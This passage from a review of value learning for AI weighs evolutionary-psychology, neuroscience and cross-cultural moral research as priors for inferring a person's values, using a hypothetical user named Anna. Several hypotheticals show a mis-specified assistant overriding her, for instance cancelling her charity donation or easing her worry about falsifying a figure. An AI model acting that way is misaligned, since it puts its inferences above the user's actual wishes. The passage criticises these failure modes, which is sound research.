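The samples also represent humanity poorly. The average age was 24 in the first wave and 29 in the second, and about six in ten participants were women. The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach, including university students, members of local communities and paid online workers. In many countries, everyone came from a single community or a university. Only about 2,500 of the 10,907 people in the 19-country comparison answered the questions about their own children, a small share for a theory that puts parenting at the top. Comparing average scores between countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that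 the questionnaire measures the same thing in every group, and careful translation does not guarantee this.

### Whether people report their motives accurately

People may have ranked caring for family above looking for sex because it sounds more respectable. Ko and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but point out that participants answered anonymously and that single people readily reported as much interest in finding a partner as in several other goals. They also argue that if respectability explained the ranking, the ranking should have varied between societies with very different attitudes to casual sex.

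The wording of the questionnaire creates another problem. People can agree that caring for family is important without doing much about it, whereas one of the mate-seeking statements is about spending a lot of time thinking about ways to meet partners. The first is closer to a value and the second to a motive. In another study, 3,214 adults instead ranked short descriptions of ten goals, and family goals again came top and mate seeking last. But these adults were interested in life coaching, their average age was 47, and most were women with partners or children. No study in the set fixes both weaknesses by combining the ranking method with the questionnaire study's broad international sample.

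Motives also predict how people feel. Among 263 American online workers, those who cared more about family were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, while those more focused on finding a partner were less satisfied and more depressed. The same pattern appeared weakly in the ten countries where Pick and colleagues measured life satisfaction in both waves. During the pandemic, the correlation with life satisfaction was 0.16 for family care and −0.20 for mate seeking.

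This does not mean an AI should discourage people from dating. Ko and colleagues suggest that people who want a partner and cannot find one are lonely. If so, the wish for a partner reflects their loneliness rather than causing it.

### Shame and pride outside industrial countries

Predicting only that people care about family, friends and safety is a weak test of a theory. The anthropologist and psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his collaborators derived a more precise prediction from similar reasoning about the need for allies. For an ancestor who depended on neighbours in hard times, the net value of stealing food was the value of the food minus the loss of the neighbours' goodwill. Someone who underestimated that loss would end up without help, and someone who overestimated it would miss worthwhile opportunities. If shame evolved to represent this loss, then the worse other people would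 think of an act, the more shame it should cause.

Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, tested this with 899 people in 15 small communities, including hunters and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon, herders in Mongolia and fishing villagers in Japan. In each community, they randomly split participants into two groups and gave both the same 12 situations, such as stealing from the community, being lazy or being ugly. One group rated how negatively they would view someone else in each situation. The other group rated how much shame they themselves would feel, with no mention of what anyone else would think.

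Within each community, the correlation between one group's shame and the other group's disapproval was at least 0.69, and the average across communities was 0.84. Shame also correlated with disapproval in the other 14 communities, averaging 0.69. Communities that were close together, or had similar languages or religions, did not agree more than the rest, which makes it less likely that they had copied one another.

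The result for pride was weaker. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, asked 567 people in ten communities about desirable situations, such as having many skills or being generous. The correlation between pride and local admiration averaged 0.66, but four of the ten correlations were not statistically significant. The average correlation with admiration in other communities was only 0.29. Pride among Japanese farmers correlated negatively with admiration in Enugu, Nigeria, at −0.62.

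The shame result is impressive, but it has a simpler explanation. People may learn which acts are bad and judge themselves and others by the same standard, without any evolved mechanism that estimates lost goodwill. Distant communities agreed, which counts against a purely local standard, although the researchers chose situations they expected to matter everywhere. In addition, participants rated imaginary situations, so the studies do not show how much shame changes what people do.

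Even so, a value learner could use the finding. It could ask Anna's neighbours how they would view an act, and estimate from their answers how much shame the act would cause her, without inferring this from her behaviour. That would help it separate her fear of disapproval from her other motives. It would still have to allow for the fact that Anna may not endorse her shame, especially if she is ashamed of her looks or an illness.

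### Curiosity, autonomy and meaning

The list leaves out curiosity, the desire to run one's own life and the desire to find meaning. The scale for wanting time alone does not measure the desire to run one's own life, because someone can love company and still hate taking orders. When other psychologists objected to the missing motives, Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010) replied in *Pyramid Power* that a motive belongs on the list only if it had a clear link to reproduction through much of human evolution and there is a strong case that it matters to all human beings.

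They argue that self-actualization fails both tests because it is vaguely defined and may appeal mainly to people in modern, individualistic societies. Meaning and wisdom fail because, although people everywhere want to make sense of the world, doing so helps with every other goal, from finding food to handling friendships, and so doesn't solve a separate problem. The same argument would exclude curiosity.

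This may be a good way to classify adaptations, but it is risky for choosing a learner's features. Schaller and colleagues accept that people may feel some of the excluded desires much more strongly than the need for status or parenting. Their tests concern the ultimate explanation of a desire, whereas a learner has to predict and serve the desire itself. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, welcomed the evolutionary revision but thought it premature to reduce self-actualization to status and reproduction.

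In a later study by Jaimie Krems, Kenrick and Neel, as described by Ko and colleagues, 565 ordinary people wrote what they would be doing right now if they were realizing their full potential, then rated how far their answers reflected each of the social motives. They rated status highest, but gave more weight to friendship and family when the question was about finding meaning.

This fits Kenrick's view that self-actualization is largely about status, but the ratings covered only motives on the list. A pianist who imagined practising for the love of music would have had to describe this as status, affiliation or another listed motive. A learner with a missing feature likewise misattributes that feature's effects to the features it has.

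### Failed experiments on mating motives

Kenrick and his collaborators also claim that activating a motive changes seemingly unrelated decisions. Pick and colleagues cite experiments in which thoughts of mating made men take more risks and women conform more. If such effects were reliable, a learner would need data on what Anna had just seen to interpret her purchases.

In *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (2015), the psychologist David Shanks and colleagues tested part of this research, the finding that romantic cues make men spend more conspicuously and take more risks. They ran eight experiments with more than 1,600 participants, and none of the experiments reproduced it. The earlier literature also showed strong signs that researchers had left failures unpublished, adjusted their analyses until they got a positive result, or both.

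These failures don't rule out real mating motives or changes in motives over time. Lasting circumstances are associated with much larger differences. People without a partner scored 1.21 standard deviations higher on mate seeking than people with one. A learner should expect Anna's weights to change when she falls in love or a pandemic starts, but it has little reason to reinterpret her spending after she sees a photograph of an attractive man.

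### How the seven motives would bias an AI

Suppose Anna turns down a promotion in another city to live near her elderly mother. A learner whose only motive for people was power would have to find some hidden advantage in staying. A learner with seven features can conclude that Anna cares more about her mother than about status, and the assistant might look for better jobs close to home. If she later accepts a promotion that keeps her near her mother, the learner can infer that she wants status as well.

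This learner would also expect the weights to change over Anna's life. If she has a baby, it would raise the weight on caring for children and lower the weight on status before seeing any change in her behaviour. That would help if she wants to work less, but if she is eager to return to work, the learner might keep interesting projects from her or assume that she works late only to pay for the child.

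Survey averages are a weak guide to any one person. The standard deviation for status was about 1.2 points, so two participants chosen at random would typically differ by more than a point, whereas the pandemic moved the average by only a tenth of a point. The prior should therefore be loose enough for a few weeks of Anna's behaviour to override it. A prior based on these samples would also reflect the priorities of people in their twenties, so it would be a poor starting point for her mother.

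The learner would do worst with people who care about distant strangers. Suppose Anna has 50 euros to spare each month and can either give it to a malaria charity or put it into her brother's savings. She chooses the charity in 73 months out of 100 and tells nobody about her choices. The savings score 1 on family care, while the donation scores 0 on all seven motives, because the people it helps are not her relatives, friends or allies. At β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives family care a weight of −1, which would mean that Anna dislikes helping her brother.

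If the learner has also seen Anna look after her family, or has a strong prior from the surveys, it will reject that conclusion and attribute the donation to a flaw in her planner instead. It may infer that she gives out of habit or falls for the charity's advertising. The assistant would then offer to cancel the donation and send the money to her brother, to correct what it had inferred was a mistake.

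In another study that Ko and colleagues describe, participants listed ten rules important to them and rated how much each rule helped with each social motive. A person's own motives were only modestly and inconsistently related to these ratings, so a learner could not work out Anna's principles from her scores on the questionnaire either.

Shame does not fully explain honesty either. In Sznycer's theory, the shame that deters an act depends partly on how likely other people are to find out. Suppose Anna refuses to falsify a figure, although doing so would please her manager and nobody could ever find out. An AI assistant that treated her honesty as fear of disapproval would infer that she overestimates the risk of being caught, and would try to help by assuring her that no one will know.

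## Emotional systems shared with other mammals

Kenrick and his collaborators built their list from the problems our ancestors faced. A designer could instead start from the brain and assume that people have certain emotions in common with dogs, rats and monkeys. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed this for AI systems that learn what people value by observing them. They informally divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A learner would start with the mammalian part and work out the rest from what people do, write and film.

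For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals for decades. He and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems, whose circuits lie mostly below the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

| System | What it does | Closest motive on Kenrick's list |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and the search for whatever the other systems require | None |
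| Rage | Directs an animal against a particular threat or rival | None |
| Fear | Makes an animal freeze and later flee | Self-protection |
| Lust | Drives courtship and mating | Mate seeking |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones | Kin care |
| Panic/grief | Causes distress at separation, which pushes animals back towards others | Affiliation |
| Play | Produces mock fights in which young animals swap dominant and submissive roles | Affiliation, in part |

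This list includes curiosity, anger and play, which Kenrick's leaves out, but it has no separate entry for status or for avoiding disease.

### Why a better prior saves examples

Sarma and Hay argue that a more accurate prior would let an AI learn from fewer examples. Suppose Anna visits her grandmother every week, and the AI is considering 100 equally likely reasons, one of which is care. Suppose also that each thing it sees her do there is twice as likely if she visits out of care as it is if she visits for any other reason. The odds against care start at 99 to 1, and each observation doubles the odds in favour of care, so the AI needs 11 observations to be 95% sure. If it started with only 7 equally likely reasons, it would need 7 observations. Needing fewer observations matters most when the AI is already acting on its guesses, because it has less time to do harm.

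A bad prior has the opposite effect. If the learner initially gives the true reason a 1 in 10,000 chance, it needs 18 observations.

Sarma and Hay also hope that an AI could find agreement where people see only conflict. They borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between a position and the value behind it. For example, one friend might want Indian food and the other Italian, but if the first just likes spices and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. They suggest that many conflicts between cultures might be similar, with different positions resting on values that all mammals share.

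The Thai restaurant works because the two values are compatible. But people with the same motive can still be in conflict, as when two mothers each want the last dose of a medicine for their own child. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) explain in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* that such conflict should be common because evolved motives depend on who has them. Each animal wants the food, the mate or the territory for itself or its relatives. So an AI that finds the shared emotion behind two positions has learned little about whether it can satisfy both.

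Sarma and Hay sometimes also describe a desirable AI as one that combines mammalian values with artificial cognition. This is a separate proposal, because a learner needs to know that people get angry but doesn't need to get angry itself.

### The dispute over Panksepp's systems

A prior based on neuroscience is only useful if the neuroscience is right. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) acknowledge that many published results in psychology and biology have failed to replicate. They propose that researchers identify the key findings behind our understanding of human values and repeat those studies first. They report no replications of their own, and in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) they were still collecting suggestions for which studies to repeat.

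The best evidence for Panksepp's systems comes from electrical stimulation. When researchers stimulate particular places deep in an animal's brain, the animal may attack, freeze or explore in an organised way, and it will learn to switch some of these currents on and others off. Patients have reported sudden terror when surgeons stimulated part of the midbrain. Young rats still play after losing their cortex, so deeper regions seem to be enough for play.

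Panksepp and his colleagues Kenneth Davis and Larry Normansell also published a questionnaire in 2003 that treats six of the systems, all except lust, as personality traits. People who score high on play tend to be extraverted, and people who score high on fear and sadness tend to be neurotic. This is decent evidence that people differ in these respects, but weak evidence about brain circuits, because a questionnaire written to measure six systems will not show whether the brain divides emotion in some other way.

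The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks it does. (The Barrett who wrote with Tooby and Cosmides is the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett.) In her view, the brain constructs each emotion from more general ingredients, including concepts that people learn from others. According to Sarma and colleagues, she also objects that much of the animal research rests on doubtful interpretations of studies that may not generalise.

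The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for research on how rats respond to threats, makes a narrower objection. He accepts that circuits below the cortex make an animal freeze and its heart race, but argues that the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex. If he is right, stimulation experiments show what controls defensive behaviour but not what the animal feels. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine think that confusing defensive behaviour with conscious fear helps explain why decades of successful research on threat responses have done so little for people with anxiety disorders.

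LeDoux's objection matters little for predicting behaviour, because it is useful to know about a circuit that makes Anna avoid her manager, whatever she feels. It matters more for an assistant meant to help her, because the assistant could get Anna to stop avoiding him and leave her just as frightened. Barrett's objection is more serious for the prior. If "fear" is a label for many different states, and people in different cultures group those states differently, a single weight on "fear" will combine states that the learner should keep separate.

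### Values as the brain's own estimates

Sarma and Hay describe where values come from but do not define them. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) offers a definition, because the usual idea of a preference ignores what happens inside the person. In one task, a child points to either a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and gets the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at the outcome would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

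Sotala's definition comes from reinforcement learning, where reward is what an agent receives now and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. A train ticket home is no fun, but it has value to someone homesick. Sotala suggests that the brain stores estimates of value partly as good or bad feelings attached to concepts. These feelings can spread, as when people afraid of snakes first refuse trips to the zoo and then become anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them. A reinforcement learning program does something similar when it passes value back from one state to the states that lead to it.

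On this definition, human values are concepts that summarise situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. Suppose Anna started playing the piano for her grandmother's praise. The piano has only instrumental value for her if she would stop as soon as the praise did, but it has become an intrinsic value if she would keep playing for years after her grandmother's death.

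A value learner would first learn what Anna finds rewarding, which might include food, emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as autonomy. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own actions by the same map, so it could not rewire her brain to give her more reward unless she would approve of that given her present values.

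The definition allows any concept to be a value, including justice, chess or a football club. But Sotala admits that the definition is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

Sotala's proposal also counts what people like as values and mostly ignores what they want without liking, a choice Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture. Research on animals and people shows that wanting and liking can occur separately. The choice excludes unwanted compulsions, but it might also exclude duties that people never enjoy, such as getting up several times a night for a parent with dementia.

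### How much genes can specify

If people learn the concepts they care about, there may be a limit to what their genes can make them value. The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward system. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, the person acquires a "friendship" shard that favours seeing friends.

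Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes could hardly create desires about learned concepts directly. Engineers who want an AI to value trees cannot write code before training that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because they do not know where or how the trained network will represent trees. Genes would face the same problem in making people fear death, since each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in its own way. Genes can wire a simple detector for cute faces to cells in the eye, because the position of those cells is predictable. Turner's examples of what genes cannot directly detect include thinking about one's family and believing that somebody has higher status. If Turner is right, the desires for status and kin care on Kenrick's list could not be inborn in any simple way.

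One could reply that every brain might store a concept such as "person" in about the same place. Turner objects that people born blind also care about others, although their brains are organised very differently. A later reviewer of the post made the better objection that evolution built circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex existed, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits. According to the reviewer, the cortex's concepts are therefore tied to old drives from the start, and just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can trigger a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this mechanism, but doubted that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

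The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection to the argument. He pointed out that genes can build a brain, just as they build a heart, without having to locate anything in the finished organ. He also argued that shard theory attributes too much to experience, because twin studies show that people's values depend partly on their genes.

These studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose scores on a measure of conservatism correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. The simplest formula doubles the difference to get a heritability of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to the home they shared. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins for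 non-genetic reasons, such as people treating them alike.

Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 2,748 papers covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. Across 17,804 traits, many of them medical, the average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for political values, and studies that found heritable differences in religiosity, moral intuitions and parenting.

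These figures are strong evidence that upbringing alone does not create values, but Turner and Pope do not claim that it does. Pope guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values. Heritability also does not show that genes specify the values themselves, since skill at mathematics is heritable even though genes do not encode mathematical knowledge.

Heritability also doesn't measure how inborn a trait is. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and illness, so the heritability of that number is close to zero. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, therefore reject using heritability to divide human behaviour between nature and nurture. Twin studies also hardly measure the effects of culture, because twins nearly always grow up in the same one. If a whole country became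 more devout, the heritability of devoutness would stay the same.

Tooby, Cosmides and H. Clark Barrett make a stronger case for inborn content. They argue that experience alone cannot teach an animal what to value, because the senses cannot detect value. A baby is an object of love to its parent, food to a predator and a home to a parasite, so something in each animal's brain has to account for the difference. They add that a motive has to be about something, so an animal that prefers to avoid snakes needs at least a rough concept of a snake. They also point out that children in American cities often develop fears of snakes, spiders and the dark but rarely of cars and stairs, which are far more dangerous to them.

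This view is closer to Turner's than it sounds. Tooby and colleagues expect evolution to use the simplest detector that works, perhaps a single cue that lets the brain sort people into male and female, with richer concepts forming later. Turner accepts inborn detectors of that kind. They disagree about whether such detectors extend to complex social motives and how many there are, with Tooby and colleagues expecting many and Turner few. Neither twin studies nor the fear of snakes can show who is right.

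### From a simple signal to a social motive

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, tries to show in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) how a short list might be enough. He divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. Genes specify the circuits of the steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part, which includes the cortex and amygdala, starts out without any knowledge of the world.

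Fear of spiders is an easy case to explain. A crude inborn detector responds to anything that skitters and draws attention to it. The learning part of the brain then associates certain thoughts with the reaction, so that eventually just hearing that a spider is behind you is enough to make you nervous.

To explain social motives, Byrnes proposes inborn detectors that respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. When these detectors fire, or when someone thinks of another person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be a guess about what the other person feels, and the steering part can react to it. Anna feels good when a friend she likes is pleased, and bad when a rival she hates is pleased.

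The same circuit could make Anna want admiration. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the friend is usually thinking about Anna, so it often rewards her when the friend enjoys thinking about her. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, suggests that this explains much of status-seeking and norm-following. If so, the desire for status, which Kenrick lists separately, would come partly from the same source as compassion.

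Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned associations, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 version of the paper still calls the account a sketch. The account gives a plausible answer to Turner's question of how genes could make people care about each other without locating the concept of a person, but its plausibility is not evidence that the brain uses this mechanism.

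### What happens to culture

Sarma and Hay's prior would lead an AI to take strong feelings too seriously, because Panksepp's systems are motives that people often do not endorse. If Anna regularly shouts at her brother, the AI can explain this with the feature for anger that its prior already includes, and might help her write a more hurtful message. She would probably prefer help with apologising.

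The larger bias concerns the third part of Sarma and Hay's division. They describe many of the things we call values as "derived entities", products of history that a learner need not start with. An AI could learn them from books and films, but Sarma and Hay say it might not keep them all. That could depend on whether they "remain meaningful in a world where other problems had been solved". They compare this to a family that escapes a war and no longer needs the habits that kept it alive.

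Sometimes this is right. People who hoarded food in a famine may be glad to stop. But suppose Anna's grandfather has died, and she wants to bury him with the rites of his church while her brother wants a cheap cremation. The learner infers that both are grieving and need comfort and their family around them. As with the two friends and the Thai restaurant, it works from these needs rather than their stated positions, and suggests a cremation followed by a long family dinner. That might satisfy everything on its list. But Anna thinks the family owes her grandfather the burial, and she would think so even if it comforted no one.

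The 2018 paper by Sarma and colleagues adds a middle layer of specifically human forms of mammalian rewards, such as group membership, storytelling and gift-giving. This does not solve the problem, because the learner could then explain the burial as loyalty to a church and might offer Anna another way to feel that she belongs to it.

The layers are also not cleanly separate. Culture largely determines which religion people learn, yet twin studies find that how religious they are is partly heritable. Caring for animals seems to be a mammalian value, but as Sarma and Hay themselves observe, the line between pets and food is hard to draw, and on a farm one animal may be both. An AI that had learned only that people care for animals could not tell which ones people would accept as food.

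We also can't tell how much a value matters to someone from how they acquired it. If shard theory or Byrnes's account is roughly right, Anna had to learn to love her grandfather in particular, just as she learned to care about his burial. An AI that discounted every value derived from simpler rewards would have to discount both.

The learner would do better to use Sotala's distinction between instrumental and intrinsic values. It could check whether Anna still keeps her church's fasts when she is abroad, where she has nobody to please and no family meal to look forward to. If she does, the learner should add the fasts to its list of her values, even though no other mammal has anything like them.

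## Evolved moral intuitions as the definition of human values

A designer could define human values as the reactions that evolution gave to almost everyone, and leave the rest to each person or society. This definition would include the belief that it is wrong to betray a friend or neglect a child, which people hold nearly everywhere, but not the fasts of Anna's church, which few people outside it keep. Roger Dearnaley proposes this definition in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* for AI systems that already aim to learn what people value and need to know what to look for.

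The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act on the wishes that converge. Dearnaley objects that nobody can tell whether those wishes would converge, or on what. He would rather start from evolutionary psychology, a science that he thinks explains what people value, why they value it and when they go wrong.

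He defines human values as all the preferences about outcomes that people have as evolutionary adaptations. Some serve a person's own interests and those of close relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that most of this money belongs to someone else. He also includes preferences for honesty, flowers and a temperature of about 24°C.

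Dearnaley defines human values by people's evolved adaptations, which avoids the mistake of treating reproduction as everyone's goal. He claims only that people have these evolved intuitions, not that the intuitions are morally correct. He admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and he expects AIs to do most of the remaining research, including working out how much of what people value is inborn.

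### A ranking with gaps

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. Dearnaley argues that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others. They firmly rank human extinction below almost anything else, but they don't rank the possible geographies of Jupiter's moons. Many utility functions fit these intuitions, because a function only has to agree with the rankings they provide.

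Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and her brother then asks her to look after his children. She can keep her promise, help her brother, or ignore both and watch television. These three options can be ranked in six ways. If nearly everyone thinks that ignoring both is the worst choice, the learner can rule out four of the six before seeing Anna do anything. It still has to learn from Anna whether her friend or her brother comes first. It also has to allow for Anna watching television anyway, because the rankings concern what is right, not what she will do.

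Used this way, evolutionary theory narrows the hypothesis space without specifying anyone's exact weights, which is roughly the restriction Skalse and Abate hoped for. Dearnaley also concludes that a powerful AI should try hard to keep options open, because extinction is permanent and people may later regret any irreversible choice.

More research might fill some of the gaps in the definition. For example, societies differ in how they balance individual freedom against social cohesion, and the definition does not specify which balance is right. But if people who grow up in danger consistently care more about cohesion, Dearnaley would count that tendency as an adaptation and add to the definition that the balance depends on how dangerous people's upbringing was.

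### When an evolved value counts as a mistake

Human tastes evolved mostly among hunter-gatherers in Africa, and many of them suit modern life badly. The standard example is a love of sugar and fat, which now gives people diabetes and heart attacks. Evolutionary psychologists call this mismatch, and it offers a value learner a principled account of when people err, which behaviour alone cannot provide. A learner that accounted for mismatch would not conclude from Anna's love of cake that she is indifferent to her health.

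But an AI that used mismatch as its test would count too many things as mistakes. Small families left fewer descendants in the Uppsala study, so an AI that gave Anna the values best adapted to her present environment might press her to have a large family. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology does not settle whether an AI should serve the values people have or better-adapted ones. When the stakes are high and there is no easy fix, he wants the AI to discuss with people what they would choose if they knew more and thought faster.

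A commenter pointed out that this brings back Yudkowsky's idea, and Dearnaley conceded that calling his proposal an alternative to it was an oversimplification. The concession matters because the proposal relies mostly on reflection to identify which desires are mistaken. Eating too much cake is a mistake because Anna doesn't want diabetes, while having one child is not a mistake if she is happy with one. Evolutionary theory helps to explain both desires, but the learner cannot use it to determine which of them to correct.

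Dearnaley's boldest claim of error concerns people who feel moral concern for AI systems. He argues that such concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so extending it to a machine that people could build to want only what is good for humans is a category error, and a dangerous one if the machine is very capable. One commenter replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, and that they would not want to switch off this conviction even if it were an error under evolutionary theory. An AI that adopted Dearnaley's theory would overrule a value that this person sincerely holds and has thought about.

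### Tribes and disagreements

Another commenter doubted that evolved values are safe to copy, because they include ambition and the desire to dominate, and they conflict both within and between people. The commenter added that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, so deriving values from evolutionary psychology would push an AI towards tribalism. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah. But he thought that intelligent people should treat the whole species, plus its pets, as the tribe in a connected world of eight billion people, some with nuclear weapons. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now.

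Dearnaley's reply is sensible advice, but it is a conclusion people can reach by thinking, and many have not reached it. An AI that defined human values as inherited intuitions would have no reason to prefer that conclusion to the tribalism it corrects.

They also disagreed about how much people share. Dearnaley's definition covers only what the great majority agree on, and he suggested that 96 to 98% of people might have the genes for these values while the rest have other variants. Judging from politics, the commenter thought the split was closer to even, at least for values that people cannot satisfy individually. Neither offered data, but that qualification is useful because a country can have only one immigration policy, while Anna can fill her flat with flowers whatever her neighbours like. The definition could therefore be a good guide to what people want from parks without settling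 the questions that divide them.

### Seven rules for cooperating

Research on moral rules around the world gives some idea of how large the shared part is. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) sets out the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, some supplied by natural selection and others by culture. Unlike Watson's theory, this one gives morality a single function without reducing it to a single value. Game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do, distinguishes several ways people can gain by cooperating, and each calls for its own rule.

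| Rule | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Help your family | Relatives share genes, so genes for helping them spread if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost |
| Help your group | People who would all gain from acting together have to coordinate |
| Return favours | Free riders can take help and give none |
| Be brave | Rivals can compete by displaying their strength, which does less damage than an all-out fight |
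| Respect superiors | The weaker rival can avoid a fight by giving way |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | Rivals who could share something need a split that both accept |
| Respect property | Rivals can avoid a fight if whoever had the thing first keeps it |

Kenrick's seven motives concern what people want for themselves and those close to them, whereas these rules concern what people praise and condemn. The two can differ, as when a coward admires courage. In value-learning terms, the rules are closer to values than to motives.

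### What ethnographers recorded

Curry and colleagues predicted that people in every society would regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good. They tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of books and articles by anthropologists and other observers. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions, chosen to limit the number that had copied from each other. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year.

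The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Agreement was moderate overall but poor for fairness, because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind as fairness. The three then settled their differences by discussion.

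Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property. No region differed significantly from the others in how often the rules appeared.

This is good evidence that few societies, if any, generally condemn these kinds of behaviour. The near-perfect score exaggerates the strength of that evidence, though, because the instructions let readers count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The evidence that every society has all seven rules is much weaker. The average society had 4.4 of them, and only nine of the 60 had a clear case of dividing disputed goods fairly. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to thin records, and they found more rules in societies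 with more paragraphs. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, warns that missing data and unrepresentative samples are general problems with such databases.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words and phrases for keeping or breaking each rule, such as "kept her promise" and "deadbeat dad", and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

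| Rule | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Favours | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The middle columns show how much the word counts overestimate. For family, the computer found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human readers had marked, but it also flagged 469 that they had not. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is probably similar in the 196 new societies, so the true percentages should be similar too. But their method cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". The larger study therefore suggests that people discuss the same moral topics in many more places, but adds little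 to the evidence that they approve of the same things.

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs, they found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Others described Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun families who encouraged children to steal from other houses. The researchers interpret such cases as conflicts between the seven rules, in which bravery outranks respect for property. This interpretation fits the thefts better than the !Kung case, because the !Kung seem to place little value on martial bravery.

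### Purity and the treatment of the dead

The main rival list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, lists the original five concerns as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire measured. The current version has six, according to *Separate and unequal*, because it splits fairness into treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to their contributions.

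In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues introduced a second questionnaire for the six foundations. They tested it with 3,902 people in 19 populations and reported that it worked well across them, but that the foundations were related to each other differently across cultures. This supports using the same list of features in many countries, but not the same prior about how the features are related.

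Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory has no separate foundations for family, returning favours, bravery or property. They also reject two of its existing foundations, because care combines kinds of help that have different causes and purity has no clear link to cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that morality-as-cooperation, in turn, neglects disgust. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom added that people everywhere care about sex and about what happens to the dead. He wrote that neighbours outraged by a man having sex with a pig are hardly upset that he cooperates badly.

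Curry and colleagues replied that much of this may be cooperation. Adultery breaks an agreement, for example, and corpses can spread disease. They suggested that people despise bestiality as a sign that a man cannot attract a mate. Some of these explanations are plausible, but if every new moral rule can count as some kind of cooperation, the theory becomes as hard to refute as Watson's.

A value learner can avoid the dispute by including purity, whatever its origin. A learner with only the seven rules would misread Anna's wish to bury her grandfather, as would one with only mammalian emotions. With a feature for purity or sacredness, it could at least consider that she might think cremation is the wrong way to treat his body.

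### Agreement on rules, disagreement on weights

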